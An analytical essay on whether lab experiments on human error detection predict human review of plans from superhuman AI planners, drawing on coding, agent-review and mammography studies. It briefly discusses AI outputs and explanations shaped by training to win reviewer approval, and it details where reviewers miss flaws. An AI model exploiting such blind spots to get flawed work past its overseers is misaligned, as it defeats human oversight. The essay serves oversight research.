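# Whether lab studies of human error detection predict oversight of superhuman planners

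## What is measured in the lab, and what would have to be predicted?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when they see a problem. Often a reviewer has to accept, reject or correct the system's work before anyone uses it. Researchers study this kind of approval by giving people work that contains errors and counting how many they catch. In most of these experiments, a competent person with enough time could have done the work unaided. A superhuman planner, by contrast, makes better plans than the best human experts in the domain, so no reviewer could have produced them. For now, almost all the evidence on how well people would review such plans comes from easier work, and how far it applies depends on what the experiments measure.

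### Why anyone would rely on a person's approval

The law partly determines what lab studies would have to predict. As Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to address risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), similarly asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes rather than a symbolic gesture.

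The other part is Eric Drexler's proposal for organising powerful AI, the "open agency" model he sets out in *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*. He contrasts it with the older picture of a single AI agent that holds its own goals, makes its own plans and acts on them. He had already questioned that picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models return a range of plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics compare and evaluate the plans, and other systems carry out the chosen one in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while further monitoring guides revisions. Drexler has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

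A human can review the plan here because it exists as a description before anyone acts on it. A single agent's plan might stay inside the system, where nobody can read it. Drexler writes of combining human guidance with delegated planning, and although he does not require human approval of every plan, the obvious time for it is between choosing a plan and executing it. He also stresses that the model describes roles, which systems of any capability could fill, so a superhuman planner fits the scheme. His claim that "the pattern scales" therefore depends partly on whether the people deciding can tell a good plan from a bad one.

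A reader who commented on *the open agency model* in an online forum doubted this, arguing that AI systems and the problems they solve will eventually outgrow human supervision. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes a related design that involves people earlier, when human representatives negotiate over principles and intended outcomes. This changes what people approve, but someone or something must still judge whether a plan would deliver those outcomes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills "scalable oversight".

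### A detection experiment from recruitment to scoring

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of these experiments. The researchers recruited 44 people with at least basic Python. Six took part in a pilot and two sessions failed for technical reasons, leaving 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated themselves intermediate programmers. Each began with two short practice problems, one of which required editing code without the AI so the researchers could confirm that everyone had the basics.

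Six main tasks followed. In each, the participant asked a coding agent to write a single function, and the agent's code went straight into the file. The researchers controlled what code the agent delivered. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers varied the order of the tasks across participants. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

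In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges. The researchers had planted a flaw that made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the flaw, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Scoring is easy in such a design because the researchers know where each flaw is. Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues counted recognition separately from repair. On the main path they traced, participants recognised 30 defects but failed to resolve four of them, and they resolved two other defects through less targeted checking. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so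 did not seem to need as much effort.

### The rates, and how they combine

Every item in an experiment like this is either flawed or sound, and the reviewer either accepts it or rejects it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | Miss (rate *m*) | Detection (rate 1 − *m*) |
| Sound item | Correct acceptance (rate *a*) | False alarm (rate 1 − *a*) |

The detection rate is the share of flawed items that reviewers recognise as flawed. The miss rate is the share of flawed items that they accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that they reject. Prevalence, written π, is the share of reviewed items that are flawed. In the programming study it was two thirds overall and one half among the tasks that passed the automatic checks. Measuring any of these rates requires ground truth, an independently known answer to whether each item is flawed.

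Papers name the rates differently, and sometimes use opposite names for the same rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which concerns people who receive recommendations from an AI system, uses "false alarm rate" for the probability of accepting incorrect advice, which is a miss rate in the vocabulary above. This rate covers only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI, so it leaves out errors that the two shared from the start.

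A miss rate alone can mislead even when the label is right. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, with the flaw as the signal. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to distinguish flawed and sound work from their readiness to reject work. The usual measure of that ability is *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a score on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who misses 60% of flaws and rejects 10% of sound plans has a *d′* of about 1.03. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at spotting flaws, and now rejects 30% of sound plans, her miss rate falls to about 31% under the standard equal-variance model. Experimenters could in principle halve a miss rate just by making participants warier, and a score that covers only the flawed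 tasks would not show how much more sound work they rejected.

What a decision-maker wants to know is something else again: given that a reviewer has approved a plan, how likely is it to be flawed? Imagine that reviewers see *N* plans. Of these, π*N* are flawed, and reviewers accept π*mN* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are sound, and reviewers accept (1 − π)*aN*. The flawed share of everything approved is therefore

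πm / (πm + (1 − π)a).

Put *m* at 0.6, which is close to the share of silent defects that the programmers left unrepaired, and assume that reviewers accept 90% of sound plans. If half of 1,000 plans are flawed, reviewers approve 300 flawed and 450 sound ones, and 40% of approved plans are flawed. If only 5% are flawed, they approve 30 flawed and 855 sound ones, and the share falls to about 3.4%. The reviewers are equally good in both cases. (Holding *m* fixed is itself an assumption, since people may pay less attention when flaws are rare.)

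Writing the same formula in terms of odds shows how much the review contributed. The odds that an approved plan is flawed equal the odds before review multiplied by *m*/*a*, which is two thirds here. Review therefore cut the odds by a third, and any further confidence in an approved plan comes from the planner's own reliability. If *m* and *a* were equal, approval would leave the odds unchanged.

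Estimating risk from a lab miss rate also requires knowing how often the planner will make errors. Experimenters choose how common errors are in their studies, usually setting the rate high so that they get enough flawed items to score, and this rate is unrelated to how often a future planner will go wrong. If the planner is very good, poor reviewers could look adequate for years because they would have few errors to miss.

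A single miss rate also leaves out severity. Suppose 98% of flaws each cause one unit of loss when missed, the other 2% each cause a thousand, and reviewers miss 60% of both kinds. The expected loss per flawed plan is about 12.6 units. If reviewers instead miss 90% of the severe flaws and still 60% of the rest, the overall miss rate barely moves, from 60% to 60.6%, but the expected loss rises by almost half, to about 18.6. These numbers are invented, but the same problem would arise wherever the worst flaws are also the hardest to see. A study that pools all flaws into one rate could not reveal it.

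### How the lab differs from the target

External validity is the degree to which a study's conclusions would hold for other persons, in other places and at other times (Trochim, *External Validity*). *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes a more technical definition that covers persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. For error detection, the convenient categories are people, tasks, settings and times. Time matters because AI systems change faster than most things reviewers have to judge, and Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that when the thing under study changes fast, the ageing of findings can become a large source of error.

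The external validity of a lab study depends on the setting it is meant to predict. A typical experiment differs from oversight of a superhuman planner in at least seven ways.

| Difference | Typical experiment | Review of a superhuman planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer skill | Recruited participants, often of moderate skill | Presumably the best experts available |
| Time | Minutes per item | Perhaps weeks, perhaps very little if the decision is urgent |
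| Help | One person with simple tools | Possibly teams, software and AI critics |
| Stakes | Payment for taking part; a miss harms nobody | Possibly large and irreversible harm |
| Source of the errors | Flaws planted by researchers | Natural errors, and errors that survive because training rewarded approval |
| Knowability of the truth | Known before the reviewer starts | Perhaps unknown until someone has carried out the plan, or even after |
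| Capability gap | Small; a good reviewer could do the work | Large; no reviewer could have made the plan |

Reviewer skill is a difference in the people, while time, help and stakes are mostly differences in the setting. The source of the errors and whether the truth can be known change the task itself, and the capability gap between the maker of the work and its reviewer changes with every generation of models. Better reviewers with more time should miss fewer flaws, other things being equal, but a wider gap should make flaws harder to see. It would therefore be premature to conclude from these differences that lab results are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

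Bowman and colleagues concede that current systems differ in many important ways from the future ones that worry them. Their preferred design, sandwiching, pairs a model with people who know less than it does and uses experts only to score the result. This recreates some of the gap between overseer and model while keeping a ground truth. It works only while experts can still tell whether the answer was right.

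Economists have argued over a similar list. In *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) reply to critics who named five differences between the laboratory and real markets: scrutiny, lack of anonymity, context, stakes and the population studied. Stakes and population have clear counterparts in the table. The table also includes the capability gap and the knowability of the truth, which have no clear counterparts on the critics' list and make the case of a superhuman planner unusual.

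### Two forecasts that need different evidence

Someone who asks whether lab results "predict" oversight may want to know the future miss rate itself, say 60% or 6%, or only the direction of an effect, such as whether reviewers with a checklist would miss fewer flaws than reviewers without one. Definitions of external validity differ in the same way. A strict version by the economist Charles Manski, quoted in *External Validity* (2015), a paper on causal inference, requires the distribution of outcomes in the experiment to match the one in the actual programme. Other definitions require only that a cause which works in the experiment also works elsewhere. In *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, Slough and Tyson (2025) call agreement in direction across studies "sign-congruence".

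Kessler and Vesterlund argue that most laboratory experiments need only the direction of an effect to carry over outside the lab, not its size. Suppose an outcome *Y* is a function of all its causes, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ), and the experiment varies *X*₁. The size of the effect carries over if *f* is separable in *X*₁ and *Y* is linear in it. The direction carries over if *Y* only rises or only falls as *X*₁ rises, and changes in the other causes don't reverse the relationship. Their example is the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay. They expect its size to differ between students and oil executives, but they expect that in both groups more people will fall for it when there are more bidders.

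Let *Y* be the miss rate, *X*₁ the time allowed for review, and the other causes everything else in the table, including the capability gap. Predicting the exact miss rate is even harder than predicting the size of an effect. Even if an extra hour of review cut the miss rate by the same number of points everywhere, the starting rate would depend on all the other causes, most of which will have changed. The miss rate can also vary widely within a single study. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 8% of the defects in one silent-defect task and 75% in another, a spread that had not appeared in their pilot. An average over those tasks seems unlikely to predict the miss rate on a plan to develop a drug.

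The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over from the lab, though it can also reverse. A written explanation from the planner might help reviewers when the planner makes honest mistakes, but mislead them when training has shaped its explanations to win approval. A study that used only planted flaws would miss this reversal because the source of the errors would not vary.

The forecast an organisation needs depends on the decision it faces. If it has already decided to use human approval and is choosing between two review procedures, it needs only a ranking of the two. If it is deciding whether human approval is enough protection to let a plan go ahead, it needs the detection rate, the prevalence of errors, and an estimate of the harm that missed errors would cause.

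## How often do reviewers miss errors in AI work today?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people who checked AI work usually recognised between two fifths and two thirds of the errors in it. They reviewed code, scores for teaching videos, completed web searches and short plans. The averages are surprisingly close for such different work, but the rates for individual tasks vary far more, which matters when applying any of these figures to a superhuman planner.

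### Errors that nothing flags

Reviewers catch errors much more easily when the errors cause a visible failure. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily spotted the defects that made automatic checks fail, but repaired only 39% of those that didn't.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. In 23 of these, they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they looked into risks that followed from the task's requirements, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, though in five cases the participant failed to see what the evidence meant. Of the 43 defects that remained, 34 were missed because nobody had run the test or found the line of code that would have revealed them. Reviewers have to guess where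 a plan might be wrong before they can check it, and most of the failures happened at that step.

Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the last three. Their repair rate for silent defects rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. They checked no more often than before, but when they checked, they recognised the defect more often. After failing a task that seemed to have gone well, one participant suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Someone approving a long plan would rarely learn so quickly that they had missed something, so the first-round figure may be closer to their situation. Practice could also explain part of the rise, and the design can't separate its effect from that of the feedback.

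Any extra alertness after a visible failure may also fade quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) once a single correct task had come in between. If that pattern held for a planner that seldom fails visibly, its reviewers would spend nearly all their time in the less alert state. But the 9.1% comes from only six people, and even if the 11 tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 41%. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

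Beginners in this study repaired 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the differences between skill levels are rough estimates.

### Experts, and errors that nobody planted

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested 12 reviewers who had teaching experience and so knew the work well. The AI system they reviewed, also called EduPanel, watches a teaching video and scores it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The reviewers first scored 12 videos on their own. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell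 them that any scores had been changed.

The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, where a catch meant an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught bigger errors more often: 29% of two-point changes, 41% of three-point changes and 55% of four-point changes, which turn the worst possible score into the best or the reverse.

These conditions were fairly favourable because Dong and colleagues had removed any planted error that a rater could not verify from the video itself. One video happened to contain an error of the kind they had tried to exclude. Its narration put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 raters accepted the explanation when they first scored it. One rater commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. The AI system flagged the mistake.

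Planted flaws could be easier or harder to see than the mistakes AI systems make on their own, so experiments with natural errors are a useful check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true, in this case about a function's output. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier study, so the errors were natural. However, the researchers picked one correct and one wrong assertion for each of 26 functions, so the 50% error rate reflects their selection rather than how often the models made mistakes.

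Participants recognised 49.0% of the wrong assertions and accepted 73.9% of the correct ones. By the earlier formula for the flawed share of approved work, about 41% of the assertions they accepted were wrong, compared with 50% of all the assertions they reviewed.

The programmers detected a slightly larger share of errors than the video raters (49% versus 44%), but they also had a much higher false alarm rate, rejecting 26% of sound work rather than 10%. *d′*, which uses both rates to measure how well reviewers tell flawed work from sound, is about 1.1 for the video raters and 0.6 for the programmers. Under the equal-variance model, the video raters would have caught about 69% of the planted errors if they had been as willing to reject work as the programmers were. Both calculations are approximate because they pool people and items, but they show that groups with similar detection rates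 may differ substantially in *d′*.

Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experienced programmers judged more accurately, but Dissanayake's more skilled participants did better. The tasks may explain the difference, since judging a single line is different from testing and repairing a function. It may also be due to chance, because Dissanayake had so few participants at either end of the skill scale.

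### Agent runs and plans

Code and video scores are not very similar to plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer by asking people to review what an AI agent had done on the web. The participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. One task in an early test was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Six times, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

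The researchers then gave 12 people finished runs by an agent using GPT-4o, two thirds of which had ended in a wrong answer. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is worrying for plan approval, because reviewers may have little else to judge a plan by.

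A final test compared the original display with a redesigned one, using 12 new participants and runs by GPT-5. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. The average confidence ratings in the published breakdown are consistent only with participants recognising 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The redesign therefore did not improve detection in this small sample. The gain in accuracy came entirely from sound answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the original display.

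Two other experiments used actual plans. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 online participants step-by-step plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and paid a bonus for accurate decisions. Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong, and participants judged 76% of its plans correctly. They accepted 88% of the plans from a conventional planner that made no mistakes. If they were just as willing to accept GPT-4o's sound plans, they recognised about 64% of its flawed ones. In another condition, participants read whether the plan was correct, and why, before they decided. They still got 12% of decisions wrong, so some of the misses in online experiments probably come from inattention or confusion about the task.

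*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 214 online participants. Each reviewed five AI plans for writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews, and the resulting drafts. The researchers had planted a wrong step in one plan, left a necessary step out of another and padded a third with irrelevant steps. Accuracy differed significantly between every pair of tasks. It was generally lower on flawed plans than on sound ones, but the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, gives the opposite result. The model also reverses the apparent benefit of asking participants about a plan's assumptions. Until someone resolves that contradiction, the study is better evidence that plans differ in how hard they are to review than that any particular remedy works.

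In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an earlier experiment with AI agents as daily assistants, some participants failed to notice that the agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted with the task's requirements.

### The figures side by side

| Study | Reviewers | Time per item | Help | Source of errors | Prevalence | Detection rate (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, mostly intermediate | About 6 to 10 minutes | Automatic checks, own tests, the agent | Planted | 50% of code that passed the checks | 42–45% recognised, 39% repaired |
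| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | – | The AI's stated reasons | Planted | About 25% | 44% (10%) |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | About 2 minutes | AI comments on most items | Natural, selected | 50% | 49% (26%) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three displays | 12 technology employees | About 5 to 9 minutes | Summaries, screenshots, full record | Natural, selected | 67% | 39–65% (0–17%) |
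| Same researchers, final test | 12 other technology employees | About 4 minutes | Web browser, full record | Natural, selected | 50% | 54% (0–8%), calculated |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o plans | 30 online participants | – | None | Natural, selected | 50% | About 64% (12%), calculated |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 online participants | Under 12 minutes | Prompts to reflect, for most groups | Planted | 60% | Differed between all tasks |

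Natural errors were not clearly easier or harder to catch than planted ones in these studies, but the studies differ in so many other ways that a real effect could easily be hidden. At least a quarter of the items in each study were flawed, so none of the experiments measured how people review a system that is nearly always right.

### Why the rate changes from task to task

Details of the programming tasks help explain why repair rates ranged from 8% to 75%. Only one participant in 12 repaired the function meant to merge overlapping class times. One wrong comparison sign made it merge back-to-back classes too. Testing exposed this only if a participant entered two classes where one began exactly when the other ended. Nine in 12 repaired the billing function that ignored refunds, perhaps because a refund is an obvious thing to try.

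With so few tasks, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Dissanayake's overall repair rate was 39%, but it would have been 32% without the billing task and 46% without the class-times task.

Kaufman and Murali found a similar range, from 10% of wrong assertions recognised for one function to 82% for another. But participants rejected correct assertions at nearly the same rates, so they could hardly tell right from wrong in either case. For the function at 10%, which lists the elements that two lists share, they rejected 8% of the correct assertions. For the function at 82%, which deals with matching parentheses, they rejected 82% of the correct ones.

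A third function gave a more encouraging result: participants recognised 75% of the wrong assertions and rejected only 18% of the correct ones. When the researchers later watched ten programmers think aloud, they saw why this one was easier. The description required every input to be an integer and the wrong assertion left that out, so anyone comparing the two clause by clause would see the gap. The error in the shared-elements function only appears if someone thinks of a list with a repeated element. (Each of these rates rests on a dozen or so judgments, so the exact values mean little.)

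A detection rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the particular set of errors. Applying a rate of 40% or 60% to a superhuman planner assumes that it will make a similar mix of mistakes. That seems doubtful to me even for the next few generations of models, since better systems may well stop making the obvious errors first. The remaining errors would then be more like the comparison sign than the missing refunds, and the lab averages would overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

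### Reviewers cannot tell when they have missed something

Reviewers are often confident when they miss errors, which makes it harder for an organisation to identify the cases that need a second reviewer. Dissanayake's participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they failed to repair. Kaufman and Murali's programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on average, whether they were right or wrong. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made these programmers more confident than having no comments did, but less accurate than exact comments did. Grunde-McLaughlin's redesigned display also raised participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

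Review time is somewhat more informative. Programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who recognised a wrong one took 123. Dissanayake's participants spent almost twice as long on the defects they dealt with, but that includes repair time. They also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded, even when the researchers compared each person's successes with that person's failures. An organisation may learn more by asking reviewers how carefully they checked than by asking how sure they are.

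### Errors without a definite answer

Most of these experiments scored people on errors with a definite right answer, but everyday review is often about whether the output suits its purpose. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded their work with AI. The students described 172 occasions when they stepped in. In 74.4% of these, the output did not suit the purpose, for instance because it was too generic or did not fit the project. Only 16.9% involved a factual, logical or technical mistake. The course centred on design, which would raise the share of suitability problems. The journals cannot give a detection rate because students recorded only the problems they noticed.

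Suitability would matter at least as much in a plan to build a factory, and it is harder to score. Scoring it was difficult even in the aquarium task, where ticket prices changed from day to day. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, one using the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

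## Have lab tests predicted error detection at work in other fields?

None of the researchers who ran the experiments on AI work described above followed their participants back to their jobs, so nobody knows whether the miss rates would hold there. Breast-screening researchers have compared performance in the lab and at work several times. A radiologist reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and either recalls the woman for further tests or returns her to routine screening. Overlooking a cancer is a miss, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. Clinics keep the images and learn from biopsies and later screening rounds what most of them showed, so researchers can have the same radiologist read the same images again in an experiment and score both readings. The results differ on whether radiologists do better in the lab or at work, partly because the researchers changed other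 things besides the setting.

### Rereading the same mammograms

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread, in the lab, mammograms they had once read in the clinic. The researchers mixed these with a common set that none of the nine had seen. Both sets were enriched, meaning they contained a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the lab (P = .035), and they differed less from one another in the clinic (P < .01).

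Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, came to a more favourable view of lab tests. They gave each of ten expert readers 200 examinations to reread, all of which the reader had reported in the previous five years. They aimed for ten cancers the reader had caught, ten the reader had missed, 20 false alarms and 160 healthy women correctly cleared, though five readers had missed fewer than ten cancers. Five of the experts reread their own set twice, at least four months apart, once at their usual workplace and once in a lab that imitated it. Both times they could see the woman's earlier mammograms. The other five reread their sets in the lab without the earlier images. Five additional experts read one of the sets twice under identical lab conditions, to measure how often experts disagree with themselves.

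The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which compares how two readings rank the same cases from least to most suspicious. Identical rankings score 1. With only two readings, the ordinary rank correlation *r* equals 2*W* − 1, so unrelated readings have a *W* of about 0.5 rather than zero. The last column below converts *W* to *r*.

| What was compared | Readers | *W* | Approximate rank correlation |
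|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical report and test at the workplace, with earlier images | 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Clinical report and test in the lab, with earlier images | Same 5 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinical report and test in the lab, without earlier images | 5 others | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Two identical lab tests | 5 more | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Soh and colleagues call values between 0.7 and 0.8 acceptable. A rank correlation of 0.44 looks weaker, but experts who read the same images twice in the same room reached only 0.54. For the groups, then, moving from real work to a test reduced agreement only slightly more than rereading did. For individual readers, *W* fell below 0.7 in six of the 15 comparisons. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because a reader can make the same mistake twice.

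The two studies had opposite results on whether readers were more accurate in tests or at work. Soh's readers tended to catch more cancers in the tests than they had at work, with little difference in false alarms. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, but a combined accuracy score was significantly higher in the tests in four of the 15 comparisons and significantly lower in none.

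The information available to the readers may explain part of the conflict. Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis, software that marks suspicious areas, only in the clinic. In an earlier study that also found better performance in the clinic, readers had ultrasound and magnified views only there. Soh and colleagues kept such aids constant. Their readers' ratings differed most from the clinical reports when earlier mammograms were missing, but different people read under that condition, so the missing mammograms may not explain the difference. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that most previous studies found that earlier images reduce false alarms without changing how many cancers people find. If so, a test that left them out would mainly exaggerate false alarms.

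The groups also scored performance differently. Gur's group compared radiologists' decisions to recall women, using detection rates, false alarm rates and how much both varied across radiologists. Soh's group counted a cancer as caught only if the reader recalled the woman for the correct breast, and also used the measure of agreement.

Choosing cases by their clinical result can by itself create a gap between clinic and lab. A full set in Soh's study contained ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at 50%. Some of those misses were presumably bad luck, so a reader who usually does better than 50% would tend to do better the next time even if nothing else changed. The five experts who read another reader's full set caught a median of 70% of its cancers, both times. A set made up mostly of cancers the reader had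 caught would have the opposite effect, making clinical performance look better than it usually is. Similarly, an organisation that tested its reviewers on AI plans they had previously got wrong would probably see better results even if the reviewers were no better at finding errors.

Soh and colleagues considered other explanations. Australian standards ask readers to keep recalls below 10% at a woman's first screening and 5% afterwards. False alarms did not rise in the tests, which counts against the idea that these limits made readers more cautious at work. The researchers could not rule out the effects of being watched, the artificial setting or the extra cancers. *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science*, a review of breast screening, lists these three among four threats to test sets. The fourth, oversimplified answers, did not apply because readers had the same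 options as in the clinic.

Where radiologists take a test probably matters little. Lewis, Borecky and colleagues (2022), in *Radiologist Self-training*, compared 562 readings of Australian test sets, some done at radiologists' workplaces and some at conference workshops, and found no overall difference. Regular screening readers caught 85% of cancers at workshops and 78% at their workplaces, while radiologists from outside the national programme raised fewer false alarms at their workplaces. However, most participants took the test in only one setting, which they had chosen themselves, and the 13 screening readers who did both showed no significant difference.

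### Picking out the weaker readers

A test can misstate everyone's miss rate and still rank people correctly. Britain's breast-screening programme gives its mammogram readers an annual test called PERFORMS and also records how they do with real patients. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test Set* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. Readers who did unusually badly on the test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, against 7.9 for everyone else (P = .002). The difference is about 9%, so the test identified readers who were, on average, slightly worse at the job. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, a 2019 conference abstract by the same four researchers, reported on 447 readers. Those with a high detection rate in real screening scored better on the test than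 those with both a low detection rate and many false alarms.

Results from Australia are harder to interpret. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 41 readers from two years before their first test set to two years after it. Those who caught more of the test's cancers went on to improve more in real screening, with a correlation of 0.69. But they also raised more false alarms on the test, and a score much like *d′*, which combines catching cancers with avoiding false alarms, had almost no correlation with improvement (0.07). The test seems to have measured readers' readiness to recall women rather than their skill at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The readers who improved had also started from a lower detection rate, so part of their gain may be a return to their usual level.

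For plan review, the British results are mildly encouraging. An organisation could use a test to choose between reviewers even if it couldn't trust the miss rate it measured. But it would need test plans that resemble the real ones and a way to check that the test still works, as the British programme can by looking at how many cancers its readers find.

### Rare errors in real work

Cancer is rare in screening, at three or four cases per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Psychologists suspected that rarity itself causes misses, and one of the best-known experiments to test this simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to Kunar's (2022) summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection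 to find low prevalence cancers*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how radiologists read mammograms at work and in a lab. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, using fictitious names and invented record numbers. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Each case went to one radiologist, and the additions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a lab session of about three hours.

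| | Ordinary work, about 1% cancers | Lab session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| *m*/*a*, the factor by which review multiplies the odds of a flaw | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The difference in misses was significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed at work were found by all six readers in the lab, so those seven were almost certainly visible. The last row uses the formula for approved work given earlier. Based on the lab session, a clearance should cut the odds of cancer to about a sixth of their previous value, but in the clinic it cut them only to about three eighths.

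This looks like the opposite of Gur's result, but Evans and colleagues used the same images with the same software markings in both settings, and roughly half the cases came with earlier mammograms. The better evidence suggests that experts catch more in a test than at work when they have the same information. Soh's results lean the same way.

Evans and colleagues could not vary prevalence without also changing the setting. Radiologists in the clinic would have noticed if half their patients had cancer, and a lab version at 1% prevalence would have required thousands of healthy images. Participants also knew that the lab session was a study, but the researchers doubt that motivation explains the gap between lab and clinic, since people should if anything try harder for real patients. Interruptions, fatigue and differences between readers remain possible explanations, though the six readers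 who took part in both phases showed a similar pattern.

### Suspicion and stopping

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account that includes two ways rarity could raise the miss rate. A searcher needs one threshold for how much evidence justifies calling something a target and another for how long to look before giving up. When targets become rare, people demand more evidence. They also give up sooner. In studies of simulated X-ray baggage described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people answered "absent" faster and looked at fewer objects when targets were rare.

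Demanding more evidence is often sensible. Let *L* be how many times likelier the evidence is if the item is flawed than if it is sound. Someone who wants to minimise expected cost should reject the item when

*L* > ((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If misses and false alarms are equally harmful and half the items are flawed, the threshold is 1. If only 1% of items are flawed, the threshold rises to 99, so a reviewer should let most doubtful cases pass. But if a miss is also 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold returns to 1, and a reviewer who has become more lenient merely because flaws are rare is making a mistake.

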